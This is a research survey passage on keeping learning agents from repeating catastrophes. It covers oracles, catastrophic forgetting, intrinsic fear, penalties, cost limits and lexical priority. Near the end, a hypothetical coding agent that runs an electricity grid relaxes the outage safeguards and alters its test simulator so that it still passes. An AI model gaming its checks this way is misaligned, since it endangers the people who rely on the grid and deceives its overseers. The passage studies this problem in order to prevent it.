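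In his model, an *oracle*, such as a quality analyst, reads records of what the agent observed and did, and decides which are catastrophic. The records can be invented, so the agent can learn about catastrophes before its first real trip, when there is no time to ask the oracle. The oracle should mark a record only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible and something people could expect it to handle. A death alone is not enough reason to mark a record. If someone falls from a bridge directly in front of a carefully driven car, the harm is irreparable, but the car made no catastrophic error.

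Christiano assumes that some policies never produce a catastrophic record, whatever the environment does. In a comment on the 2019 repost, Rohin Shah objected that this fails if the environment can do anything and the oracle judges only outcomes, since some environment would then produce the bad outcome regardless of the agent's actions. Either the environment must have limits or the oracle must judge the actions too. Judging decisions, as Christiano's first condition requires, avoids the problem, but then the goal is no longer to prevent every terrible outcome. Shah also doubted that a separate effort against catastrophes is always necessary, because an agent willing to accept correction may know enough to avoid them.

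In a later post, *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano divides the alignment problem roughly into "low stakes and handling catastrophes". A situation is low-stakes if a few decisions can't matter much, so that only average behaviour over a long period matters. Designers can then let a system make mistakes, collect the results and retrain it before serious harm builds up. Christiano starts with the low-stakes half because he knows how to define it and is less sure how to formulate the problem of catastrophes.

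The formal condition resembles sublinear regret. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can lose, k the number of decisions that pass before retraining takes effect, and T the total number of decisions. The system's total score should then be within about ρk√T of a fully aligned system's. Suppose a car makes 10,000 trips worth 10 points each and retraining takes 10 trips. If one bad decision loses at most 1 point, the permitted loss is on the order of 1 × 10 × 100 = 1,000 points, or 1% of the total. If it can lose 100 points, the permitted loss is as large as the total, so the guarantee rules nothing out. In the formula, a longer run always fixes this because the total grows faster than √T, but a longer run can't make up for a fatal crash.

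Low stakes do not guarantee safety, because many small errors can add up to a catastrophe. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that every large change has to happen in small pieces over thousands of days. AI systems could still do great damage there if people did not understand the pieces. A ban on single catastrophic actions would not prevent this damage, because each decision would be only a minor error.

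### The dispute over "safe exploration"

Researchers call learning without serious accidents *safe exploration*, but they disagree about what counts as an accident. In machine learning, the term usually means that the agent makes no harmful mistakes while it learns. Critics of this usage ask from whose point of view something is an accident. For the engineer, every unintended failure is an accident, so preventing accidents covers most of AI safety. For the agent, an accident would be something that it did not intend or would not endorse afterwards. This definition makes sense only if the agent has goals, and avoiding such accidents is then just part of pursuing them well.

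Suppose a car has learned to optimize only for speed. Sliding into a ditch is an accident by both the car's objective and the engineer's, but hitting a pedestrian without slowing down is an accident only by the engineer's.

The critics prefer to define safe exploration by how agents train. Within an episode, a car may brake gently to find out whether the road is icy, which helps it drive more safely in the same episode. Across episodes, it tries unusual steering commands to provide data for training. This exploration earns no reward in the current episode, so the designer has to add it, for example as random noise. Safe exploration would then mean reducing the harm this added exploration does to the reward.

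Defenders of the engineer's point of view answer that it works well for present systems. An engineer who wants to train a car without collisions knows that collisions are bad and can build that knowledge into the training. When these defenders asked for a case that the two definitions would classify differently, their opponents replied that "accidental mistake" is too unclear a concept to provide one. Others doubt the distinctions that both sides draw. They argue that people learn without episodes, so the two kinds of exploration may merge in future systems, and that no sharp line separates accidents from lesser harm. For example, a robot arm that hits a table has had an accident, but engineers also want it to avoid movements that slowly wear out its joints.

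For a car on a public road, the engineer's definition has a clear advantage. A definition based on lost reward covers a pedestrian's death only if someone has included it in the reward, and one based on the agent's goals covers it only if the agent has learned a goal that such a death would frustrate.

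## Forgetting: how agents return to catastrophes they have already met

A self-driving car whose reward includes a penalty for killing a pedestrian may still kill more than one. It may learn to keep clear of people, drive safely for a long time and then forget what it learned. Lipton and colleagues warned of a car that would have to hit a few pedestrians every so often to remember to avoid them.

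*Catastrophic forgetting* is a neural network's loss of what it learned earlier as it trains on new data. The term covers any such loss, including forgetting how to park, and does not imply crashes or deaths. Forgetting leads to catastrophes only if the network forgets that an action is dangerous.

### How the cycle works

Lipton and colleagues studied the *deep Q-network*, or DQN, a learner best known for playing Atari video games. For each action in a state, the network estimates a *Q-value*, the total reward the agent will earn if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible. The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q-value. It stores recent experiences in a *replay buffer* and trains the network on random samples of them.

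A DQN can return to a catastrophe in four steps:

1. The agent crashes several times. The crashes enter the buffer, training lowers the Q-values of the actions that led to them, and the agent stops taking those actions.
2. The agent now drives safely, so its new experiences contain almost no crashes. Once the buffer is full, they replace the oldest records, including the crashes.
3. Training continues without examples of crashes. Each update changes weights that the network uses for many states, so the Q-values in dangerous situations drift, and no data corrects them.
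4. Eventually the Q-value of a catastrophic action rises above that of the safe one. The agent takes it, crashes, and the cycle starts again.

A heavier penalty doesn't break the cycle, because it stops affecting training once the records that contain it leave the buffer. Keeping every record only slows the cycle down. Suppose a car has recorded 1,000 crashes and never deletes a record. After 100 million steps, crashes make up one record in 100,000. If the network trains on 32 random records at a time, a crash appears in only about one update in 3,000.

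### Why a lookup table remembers

A learner that keeps its estimates in a lookup table does not forget in this way. Suppose a car can take a bend at 30, 40, 50 or 60 km/h. The first three speeds earn 3, 4 and 5 points, while 60 km/h causes a crash that scores -100 points. One version of the car stores a separate estimate for each speed. Another fits a straight line to the results in its buffer, which at first holds one trip at each speed. After more trips at the three lower speeds, the crash drops out of the buffer.

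| Speed | Actual result | Lookup table | Line with the crash in the buffer | Line after the crash has left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 3 | 3 | 24 | 3 |
| 40 km/h | 4 | 4 | −7 | 4 |
| 50 km/h | 5 | 5 | −37 | 5 |
| 60 km/h | −100 | −100 | −68 | 6 |

With the crash in the buffer, the line steers the car away from 60 km/h. Without it, the line fits the remaining data perfectly and makes 60 km/h look like the best choice. In the lookup table, a trip at 40 km/h changes only the entry for 40 km/h, so the entry for 60 km/h stays at −100 until the car tries that speed again. (A car that explores at random might still do so by chance, but not because it forgot.)

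A neural network is much more flexible than a straight line and could fit all four results. But once the crash is missing from the data, nothing keeps the network's estimate for 60 km/h accurate either.

Lookup tables are impractical for most real tasks. If a car had only ten sensors with 100 possible readings each, its table would need 10²⁰ rows, and recording a crash in one row would not change the row for a nearly identical situation. A network can apply what it learned from one crash to similar situations because they share weights, but those shared weights also allow it to forget.

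### A hill, a pole and three video games

To demonstrate the problem, Lipton and colleagues designed a simple game, Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a hill that slopes upward to the right, at a position between 0 and 1, and starts each episode somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75. On each turn the player moves 0.01 to the left or right, plus random noise, and earns a reward equal to the current position. A player who moves past either end falls off, which ends the episode and counts as a catastrophe.

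A good player climbs to a point safely below the top and stays near it, moving left when above it and right when below. A player who keeps walking right from the middle of the hill falls after about 50 turns, having earned about 38 points. A player who stops at 0.9 earns about 37 points in the same 50 turns and goes on earning 0.9 per turn.

An ordinary DQN quickly learns to avoid the edge. With further training, however, its policy collapses into moving right from every position, and the player walks off the hill. Lipton and colleagues attribute the collapse to the shape of the reward. In the places the player still visits, reward increases with height, so a network that rarely trains on falls can come to favour climbing even at the edge, just as the straight line favoured 60 km/h. They expect similar trouble with a vehicle that is rewarded for travelling faster.

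The same weakness appeared in Cart-Pole, a standard test in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. The agent earns one point for every time step until the pole falls or the cart leaves the screen. A perfect policy never fails, but the DQN settled into a constant rate of failures.

The other three tests were Atari games, where each lost life counted as a catastrophe. In Freeway a chicken crosses a busy road, in Asteroids a ship shoots rocks and has to avoid colliding with them, and in Seaquest a diver shoots fish and has to surface for oxygen.

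### Intrinsic fear

Lipton and colleagues' remedy, *intrinsic fear*, adds a second neural network that learns to recognize danger. Someone must identify catastrophes after they happen, but doesn't have to predict them.

After each catastrophe, the algorithm puts the last k states before it into a danger store, where k is the *fear radius*, and the earlier states of that episode into a safe store. For a car that hit a lorry, the danger store would contain the last moments of the approach. The second network, the *fear model*, trains on equal numbers of states from the two stores and learns to tell dangerous states from safe ones. Its output F(s), between 0 and 1, estimates how likely a catastrophe is within k steps of state s.

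The danger store never discards anything, which is practical because catastrophes are rare. Danger states therefore make up half of the fear model's training data, no matter how long ago the last catastrophe happened.

The fear model then changes what the DQN learns. Suppose an action earns reward r and leads to state s′. Leaving out the discount on later rewards, ordinary training moves the action's Q-value towards r plus the highest Q-value available in s′. Intrinsic fear moves it towards

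r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′),

where a′ ranges over the actions available in s′ and λ, the *fear factor*, sets the size of the penalty. In Adventure Seeker, λ was 40. If the fear model gives a position near the edge a score of 0.9, the target falls by 36 points, more than the player could earn in 35 turns. A score of 0.01 lowers it by only 0.4. Lipton and colleagues raised λ gradually from zero because large values made training less stable.

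The fear model may exaggerate rare dangers because half of its training data comes from the danger store, so its score is not a true probability. If a state is equally common in both stores, its ideal score is 0.5, even if a catastrophe follows it only one time in a million.

Researchers still store safe and unsafe experience separately. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) describes a network that estimates the probability of staying safe over the next few steps. The network trains on separate buffers for the two kinds of experience, because unsafe events become rarer as the policy improves.

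### How much reward the penalty can cost

A penalty for approaching danger could make an agent too cautious, but Lipton and colleagues proved a limit on how much reward it loses. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the best policy without the penalty spends at most a fraction ε of its time in the danger zone. The best policy with the penalty then earns, on average, at most λε less per step, where λ scales the penalty.

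To prove this, let η be the average reward of the original best policy. The penalty lowers this policy's reward by at most λ in each danger state, so the policy still averages at least η − λε with the penalty. The best policy under the penalty must average at least as much. Removing the penalty can only raise that policy's average, so its average reward without it is also at least η − λε.

In the Atari games, λ was 0.5. If a perfect player spent 1% of its time in danger, the bound would allow a loss of 0.005 per step. With the λ of 40 from Adventure Seeker, it would allow a loss of 0.4 per step for the same 1%. At 2.5%, the allowed loss would equal the largest possible reward, so the bound would guarantee nothing.

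The bound is useful only if ε is small, that is, if a very good agent rarely comes near a catastrophe. This is plausible for a robot in an empty warehouse, but less so for a car on a two-lane road, where one turn of the wheel toward oncoming traffic can cause a head-on collision. If the danger zone includes every state from which a crash is possible within a second or two, even the best driver spends much of each trip in it. A shorter fear radius would shrink the zone but also give the car less warning.

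A second theorem allows for mistakes by the fear model. The loss they cause is roughly inversely proportional to the number of training examples. But danger examples come from catastrophes, and with a fear radius of 5, collecting a thousand danger examples takes about 200 catastrophes. Neither theorem limits how many catastrophes the agent causes.

### Where intrinsic fear worked and where it failed

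On Adventure Seeker, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. This is much better than falling periodically forever, but an agent that falls twice while learning has still broken the "never twice" rule.

The fear radius mattered in Cart-Pole. With a short radius, some agents survived for millions of steps while others failed often. In the unsuccessful runs, the fear model signalled danger only in the last five moves before a failure, when the agent could no longer save the pole. In the better runs, the model often gave intermediate scores of 0.1 to 0.5, which let the agent correct its course earlier. A fear radius is useful only if it includes states from which the agent can still avoid a catastrophe. Lipton and colleagues settled on a radius of 20 for this task.

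They also tried a simpler remedy, training the ordinary DQN more often on catastrophic states. The DQN did no better than before, and they concluded that the agent needs the wider danger zone. The remedy probably failed because replaying a crash directly teaches the network only about the final step, and the decisive mistake may have come earlier.

The Atari results were mixed. In Asteroids, intrinsic fear raised the score and reduced the number of lost lives. In Freeway, the ordinary DQN never scored in a few thousand episodes, while the agent with intrinsic fear learned quickly. In Seaquest, the score rose but the agent lost lives about as often as before. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have found a way to trade lives for points, which is possible because the fear penalty discourages dangerous actions without forbidding them.

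### Do newer agents still forget?

Other agents besides DQNs have this problem. Saunders and colleagues trained a different kind of agent on Pong, and it stopped attempting catastrophic actions entirely only after they switched learning off and made the policy deterministic. Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that newer agents forget too. Most of those discussed here measure whether an agent can still do an earlier task, and none tests whether it returns to an irreparable catastrophe it had learned to avoid.

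In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) taught simulated cars to park in four kinds of space, one after another, with 500,000 training steps for each kind. They compared three algorithms. PPO trains only on data from its current policy, then discards that data. Drama trains a PPO agent inside a learned model of the environment. SAC keeps its last million steps in a replay buffer.

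PPO and Drama lost most of their skill at perpendicular parking as soon as training moved on to diagonal spaces. SAC kept the skill until about step 1.25 million, when new data had replaced half of the perpendicular parking data in its buffer. When the four tasks came in random order, all three algorithms learned each task about as well as they did when trained on it separately. The networks could therefore hold all four skills, and the order of the data caused the forgetting. An episode could fail because the agent crashed or ran out of time, and the published success rates do not separate the two.

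A larger buffer may not be enough. In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, Nijjer (2026) trained agents on four small grid worlds in sequence and kept every experience. Each agent had a *world model*, which predicts what will happen, and an *actor*, which chooses what to do. On one task, the average score fell to 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25 in three runs, below the 0.6 needed to pass. The world model still recognized success on that task as well as before, but the actor no longer used this knowledge. When the actor regularly imitated its best imagined attempts at old tasks, the agents kept all four skills in all three runs. One of the four tasks included deadly lava, but the agents forgot a different one.

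*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of whether agents forget safety rules. A simulated robot arm had to close a tap, push a button and close a drawer, then do all three again, without tipping over a coffee mug in the way. The rule about the mug never changed, but an agent trained with a standard method for limiting harm tipped the mug much more when it moved from the tap to the button, and again when it returned to the button later. Coursey and colleagues conclude that the agent forgot the safety rule when the reward changed.

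Another agent avoided these spikes. Its training subtracted five times the mug's tilt from the reward and discouraged changes to weights that had mattered for earlier tasks. But it completed only 14% of its tasks, compared with 85% for the first agent. A tipped mug is at worst a costly error, since the episode continues and the arm can in principle set the mug upright. Coursey and colleagues leave open the problem of rules that an agent must never break.

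### Forgetting in language models

Developers often train a finished language model further to give it a new skill. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to reproduce example answers, usually written by people or another model. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared how much the two methods damage performance on other tasks, including two tests of safe behaviour. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, in percentage points of accuracy.

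| New skill | Fine-tuning: new skill | Fine-tuning: other tasks | Reinforcement learning: new skill | Reinforcement learning: other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| General knowledge | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |

Chen, Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to *on-policy* data, answers the model itself produces as it trains. Fine-tuning also caused much less forgetting when they had the model generate new examples at the start of each pass through the data.

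Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, reached a similar result with language models and a robot model. They found that forgetting depends on how far training moves the model's answers on the new task from its original ones, and that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the original. When they fine-tuned a small image classifier on examples built to keep this distance as small as possible, it forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. Chen, Razin and colleagues report that this distance did not always predict forgetting in their experiments.

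Reinforcement learning doesn't fully prevent forgetting. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier tests often used old datasets that the models might have already seen, making the skills easier to keep. They trained a model that handles images and text on five newer tasks in sequence. With fine-tuning, average accuracy fell from 63% just after each task to 40% at the end of the sequence. With GSPO, the best of the standard reinforcement learning methods they tried, it fell from 70% to 56%.

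Models can also forget within a single training run. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compared versions of models saved during fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. On between 6.4% and 56.1% of the questions, depending on the model and the test, the last version answered incorrectly although an earlier one had answered correctly.

The advantage of on-policy data may not extend to catastrophes. When a language model trains on its own answers, its behaviour stays close to what it already does. But a car that trains only on its own safe driving gets no examples of crashes, which starts the cycle that Lipton and colleagues describe. Evidence that reinforcement learning preserves a model's arithmetic is therefore weak evidence about whether a car will retain what it learned from a crash a million kilometres ago.

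One remedy for language models, as for DQNs, is to keep old examples in the training data. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that mixing in data from a model's original training greatly reduces forgetting. Fine-tuning can also make a model less safe, even when the new data is unrelated to safety. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found that adding a small, varied set of examples in which the model refuses harmful requests limited this damage. Like the danger store, this set keeps examples of what to avoid in the training data after the model's ordinary tasks stop providing them.

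## Penalties, cost limits and absolute bans

An agent that remembers a crash perfectly can still cause another if the gain outweighs the penalty. A designer might therefore try to build a ban on accidents into the agent's objective by setting a very large penalty for them, limiting their expected number, or ranking safety above every other goal.

### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a shortcut earns a car g points but causes an accident with probability p, and the designer subtracts r points for an accident. The shortcut is worth g − pr points on average, so a car that maximizes expected reward takes it whenever g > pr. If the shortcut earns 1 point and causes an accident one time in a million, the penalty has to exceed a million points to keep the car from taking it.

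No finite penalty rules out accidents altogether. With a penalty of 2 million points, the car refuses this shortcut but accepts one that gains 1 point at a one-in-3-million risk of an accident. After 3 million such shortcuts, it will on average have caused one accident and gained a net 1 million points.

Raising the penalty further eventually stops the car from driving at all. If a useful trip earns 10 points and carries a one in 10 million risk of a fatal crash even with careful driving, any penalty above 100 million points makes staying parked the better choice. The designer needs a reasonable estimate of both risks to set the penalty between these two extremes.

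The car also needs estimates of the risks, which it usually has to learn from experience. If it has taken a shortcut a thousand times without an accident, it may estimate the risk at zero, and the expected penalty is then zero however large the finite penalty for an accident.

### Why rare, large penalties make learning noisy

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, analysed how large the penalty for an accident must be when a car is learning to overtake. An accident scores −r, and every other attempt scores between −1 and 1, with smooth, completed manoeuvres near the top. If r is too small, reckless driving can score higher on average because it completes more manoeuvres. To keep the probability of an accident down to p, r must be much larger than 1/p. They give one in a billion as an example of an acceptable p.

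Such a penalty makes the scores extremely variable. The variance is the average squared distance of a score from the mean. For an accident, that squared distance is about r², and accidents happen with probability p, so the variance is roughly pr². The table shows the effect when the designer sets r to 10/p, so that accidents lower the average score by 10 points in every row.

| Probability of an accident | Penalty | Standard deviation of the score | Attempts needed for a standard error of 1 point |
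|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 316 | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 10 million | 10,000 | 100 million |
| 1 in a billion | 10 billion | 316,000 | 100 billion |

Suppose the car in the middle row makes 100,000 attempts. There is a 90% chance that it has no accident. In that case, the accident loss estimated from its records is zero. If it has one accident, the estimate is 100 points per attempt, ten times the true figure.

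These errors directly affect what the car learns. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used a *policy gradient* method, which makes the actions in a run more or less likely in proportion to the run's total score. Each run of the merging manoeuvre they studied contains about 250 decisions. A crash that scores −10 million therefore counts against all 250, with ten million times the weight of a perfect run, although perhaps only one or two caused the crash. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, such as a typical score, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that the same noise affects estimates of the baseline. They add that any method based on expected reward needs about 1/p runs to include even one accident.

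Engineers can reduce the noise by training on the informative cases. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) describes driving data in which ordinary events contribute nothing, on average, to the estimate that guides learning, so the learner can discard them and use only crashes and near misses. Near misses are especially useful because they are more common than crashes and harm nobody, but the learner still has to collect enough of them.

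A designer can also reward caution before anything goes wrong. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) combines a large collision penalty with a reward at each collision-free step that helps the car anticipate danger. The car learned to drive safely even with the penalty set to zero, though it still received no reward after a collision. Such frequent signals avoid much of the noise. But losing all later reward is itself a finite penalty, so a large enough gain could still outweigh it.

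### Limits on expected harm

Instead of putting a price on accidents, a designer can limit their number. A *constrained Markov decision process* adds two things to an ordinary one: a cost for each step, separate from the reward, and a limit d on the total expected cost. The agent has to

maximize E[Σ γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗC(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d,

where R is the reward, C the cost, E the average over everything that might happen, and γ the discount on later steps. If a collision costs 1, everything else costs 0 and there is no discount, the total cost is the number of collisions. A limit of 0.01 then permits an average of one collision per 100 episodes, or 100 in 10,000.

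The best policy may cause as many errors as the limit allows. Suppose a car can take a fast route that earns 10 points and causes 0.03 collisions per trip on average, or a slow route that earns 7 points and causes none. If the limit is an average of 0.01 collisions per trip, the car does best by choosing the fast route at random on one trip in three. It then averages 8 points and the full 0.01 collisions allowed. Because the limit applies only to the number of collisions, they could all come from the same mistake on the same corner.

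This limit also implies a penalty. At 100 points per collision, the fast route loses 3 points on average and the two routes are equally good. *Lagrangian* methods, a common family, search for this penalty automatically, raising it while the agent exceeds its limit and lowering it while the agent is below the limit.

A lower limit permits fewer collisions but is harder to verify. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, engineers would need about 3 million episodes without a collision. At a limit of zero, the only acceptable policy may be to stand still. Shperberg and colleagues' main objection to constrained methods is that either the agents repeat their mistakes, or the limit is so low that they avoid mistakes by giving up reward.

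One stricter version applies the limit to the expected cost in every state, so a car cannot offset a reckless turn with a hundred kilometres of safe motorway driving. Small risks still add up. If a car may run a one-in-a-million risk of collision at each step, and each episode has 250 steps, the limit permits about 2.5 collisions in 10,000 episodes.

Another version requires the total cost to stay within the limit *almost surely* (with probability 1) instead of on average. Collisions are counted in whole numbers, so a limit of 0.01 would then forbid them entirely. That is hard to guarantee on a public road, because another driver may hit the car. The requirement is more practical for harm that builds up gradually. A designer could allow a car five seconds per trip at less than a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, and include the remaining seconds in the state so that the car can drive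 more cautiously as they run out.

Shperberg and colleagues also discuss methods that consider the whole spread of results, not only the average. One of these uses *value at risk*, the loss that the agent exceeds in only a small share of episodes, such as 1%. A crash that happens once in 1,000 episodes falls entirely within that 1%, so it may not affect the measure. Shperberg and colleagues conclude that these methods also allow repeated mistakes unless the designer sets the threshold so strictly that the agent earns little reward.

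### Absolute priority for safety

A designer who doesn't want any amount of reward to offset an accident can rank safety first, so that reward matters only when choosing between equally safe options. Philosophers call this *lexical priority* because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

An infinite penalty removes important distinctions between risks. Martin Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, imagines a doctor with three medicines for a fatal disease. All three cure it, but they kill the patient with probabilities of 20%, 1% and one in 100 million. If death carries an infinite penalty, all three have the same expected value, because infinity times any positive probability is infinity, and the doctor may give any of them. A score with separate parts for deaths and everything else avoids this,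 because the doctor compares the risk of death first and chooses the third medicine.

But a two-part score still handles everyday risks badly. In another of Smith's examples, a friend has a headache, and driving to the pharmacy for painkillers has a one in 100 million chance of killing someone. Since the risk of death comes first in the score, the drive is wrong no matter how many headaches it would relieve. A self-driving car with this objective would stay parked whenever parking was even slightly safer than driving. It might still take a patient to hospital if the objective also counted the patient's risk of dying at home.

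Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006) raised the general problem in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot the skier. Suppose an absolute rule forbids killing an innocent person but not someone who is deliberately attacking others, and nobody knows whether the skier is acting deliberately. The rule then has to specify how probable the skier's innocence must be before shooting is forbidden.

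Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extended the objection to every theory that gives one consideration absolute priority over another. A rule that applies to any risk above zero forbids almost everything, including driving, while a rule that applies only when the harm is certain almost never applies. The remaining option is a threshold between the two.

### Why small risks are hard to exempt

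Thresholds cause a problem when risks combine. Suppose a rule forbids any action with more than a one in a million chance of killing someone, and a car could make two separate deliveries, each with a risk of 0.9 in a million. The rule permits each delivery whether or not the car makes the other, but it forbids a plan to make both, because the combined risk is about 1.8 in a million. Huemer considers it implausible that two independent actions could each be acceptable and yet be unacceptable together.

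The designer could apply the threshold to the car's total risk, much as Moldovan and Abbeel's δ applies to a whole policy, but then even very careful driving would eventually exceed it and the car would have to stop for good. It is also unclear which cars' risks to add together. If the whole fleet shares one threshold, a car may have to stay parked because other cars drove yesterday, but if each car has its own, the company can permit more risk by buying more cars. Huemer describes the same difficulty with juries, where the proof needed to convict would depend on how many people the jurors, or all other juries, had already convicted.

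In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) defend thresholds by basing them on what each individual is entitled to object to. On this view, the two deliveries could both be acceptable if they endangered different people, because neither person would face more than the permitted risk. This suits traffic fairly well, since a fleet spreads its risks over many pedestrians, but it works less well for someone who crosses the same busy street every day.

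Huemer finds a worse problem with limits on the risk to each person. Suppose the limit is 10%, and a soldier can end a war either by shooting a man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant or by firing a missile at one of ten cities chosen at random. The missile would certainly kill a million innocent people, but no individual would face more than a 10% risk. The limit forbids the shot and permits the missile. A rule for cars based only on the risk to each pedestrian could likewise permit an action certain to kill someone in a group of strangers while forbidding one that poses a small risk to a single known person.

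Another approach is to ignore risks below some threshold probability. Smith shows that the result can depend on how finely the possible outcomes are divided. Suppose a trip has a one in a million risk of a fatal crash, and the designer ignores any outcome with a probability below one in 5 million. If the designer treats the crash as a single outcome, it is counted. If the designer lists it separately for each of ten equally dangerous streets, each crash has a probability of one in 10 million and all of them are ignored. With fine enough divisions, even a safe arrival is split into outcomes that fall below the threshold, so the designer has no outcomes left to compare.

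Smith proposes deciding which risks to ignore by how *abnormal* the outcome would be, meaning how much explanation it would need. A fatal crash on a short drive with a sober driver and working brakes would need a special explanation, so the driver may ignore that risk. If the driver is drunk, a crash needs less explanation and the risk counts. Splitting the drunk driver's risk into a separate risk for each street doesn't make it ignorable, because a crash on one particular street needs no more explanation than a crash somewhere.

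However, this measure has the opposite weakness when there are many trips. By Smith's rules, "a crash on at least one trip" is exactly as abnormal as the least abnormal individual crash. A company that makes a billion trips could therefore keep treating a fatal crash as abnormal even though at least one was almost certain. This may be reasonable for a single driver, but a fleet operator has to plan for those deaths.

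In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach proves part of the objection by showing that no rule can meet a set of modest requirements if it judges an action by its own risks alone, without comparing it with the alternatives. The requirements include permitting some risky actions, forbidding others even though harm is not certain, and permitting only the less wrongful of two equally beneficial actions when the agent must choose between them.

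Two other kinds of rule do meet the requirements. The first is the two-part score, which always permits at least one option because it compares them. For the car, that option is usually to stay parked. The second caps the total value of benefits below the value of avoiding the wrong. Suppose the benefits of driving can never add up to more than 100 points and a death subtracts 101. No number of trips could then justify a certain death, but a first trip worth 1 point could justify a risk of death of almost 1%, which is far too high for a car. A designer could subtract many more points for a death, but that leads back to the arithmetic of penalties.

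Huemer prefers to give up absolute priority. If a harm that is certain to happen counts against an action with weight W, a probability p of that harm counts with weight p × W. This is the same calculation as for a finite penalty. It avoids the paradoxes, but it means a large enough benefit can justify any harm.

### Banning actions instead of risks

An absolute rule is much easier to follow if it forbids particular actions instead of any chance of a bad result. Huemer notes that zero tolerance could be plausible for features that many actions have no chance of having. Every car trip might kill someone, but most trips do not include accelerating to 50 km/h when the distance sensor shows an obstacle ten metres ahead. A car can check for that combination before it acts, without estimating how likely a death is. Shperberg and colleagues use a ban of this kind, in which agents check each action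 against a list of state-action pairs that have already led to catastrophe.

The wording of such a ban affects how certain the car can be that it is complying. If the ban refers to a stopped lorry rather than a sensor reading, the car may mistake the lorry for a bridge, so the designer again has to decide how much doubt is acceptable. A ban on acting against a sensor reading avoids this doubt, but it protects nobody when the sensor is wrong. Uncertainty about compliance is also a problem for the *doctrine of double effect*, which in its absolute form forbids intentional harm to innocent people but can permit harm that is only a foreseen side effect. People could obey it without calculating risks if they were certain what they intended, but Huemer reports that Jackson and Smith doubted anyone can be completely certain of this.

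Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also placed their bans outside the learned part of the system. The learned part chooses what they call *Desires*: a target speed, a position in the lane, and whether to give way to each nearby vehicle, go ahead of it or keep clear of it. A fixed planner then looks for the path over the next second that best fits these choices. It must reject any path that leaves the road or comes close to where another vehicle is likely to be at about the same time. The learned part can therefore be trained for comfort and for negotiating with other drivers, without a huge penalty to teach it to avoid collisions.

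They say these bans guarantee safety, but the guarantee depends on the planner's predictions. If another driver swerves unexpectedly, a permitted path can still end in a collision. They tested the design on simulated merging traffic, using company software unavailable to outsiders, and called the result a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment.

A ban on identified actions guarantees that the car will never take those actions, but it doesn't limit the risk of any other action. The ban also depends on someone knowing which actions to include.

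### How much a safe objective has to specify

There may be far too many harmful possibilities to list. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer must tell a very capable agent to make its objective safe. They consider *consequentialist* objectives, which score only outcomes, not the actions that produce them.

In one example, a coding agent runs the software for an electricity grid. Its objective rewards few outages and good results in a simulated safety test. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent relaxes the thresholds that trigger them, then changes the simulator so the software still passes. Both changes improve its score and make a catastrophic blackout more likely. The designer can forbid these two tricks after discovering them, but the agent may find others.

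Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with the results of two hypothetical agents. The first knows neither its surroundings nor what the designer wants, and is mostly useless but harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and stays down. The second knows its surroundings perfectly but pursues an arbitrary goal, so it may rearrange the world in ways that suit nobody. They call a result catastrophic if its expected value to the designer is below a safety threshold set somewhere between the expected values of these two agents' results. The harm doesn't have to be irreparable.

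Their main theorem makes several assumptions:

1. The designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment.
2. The agent then maximizes that objective perfectly, with full knowledge of the environment.
3. The values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one is good reveals nothing about another.
4. Which outcomes the agent can bring about is independent of which ones the designer values.

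For the agent to stay above the safety threshold, the objective must then contain at least

(1 / a) × KL

bits of information about what the designer wants. Here a is the *attainability* of the easiest outcome to bring about, meaning the average chance that a capable agent could produce it if it tried. KL is the same divergence as in the bandit problem, measured in bits. It compares the safety threshold with a level slightly above what an agent achieves with an arbitrary goal.

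The factor 1/a appears because the designer has to supply alternatives if the agent probably can't reach a given safe outcome. If each safe outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the agent will have to go through about a million on average to find one it can reach.

In the grid example, an outcome is an entire future of prompts, data and logs. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one safe outcome might take terabytes and that the designer might need to describe millions or billions of them, which would be impossible.

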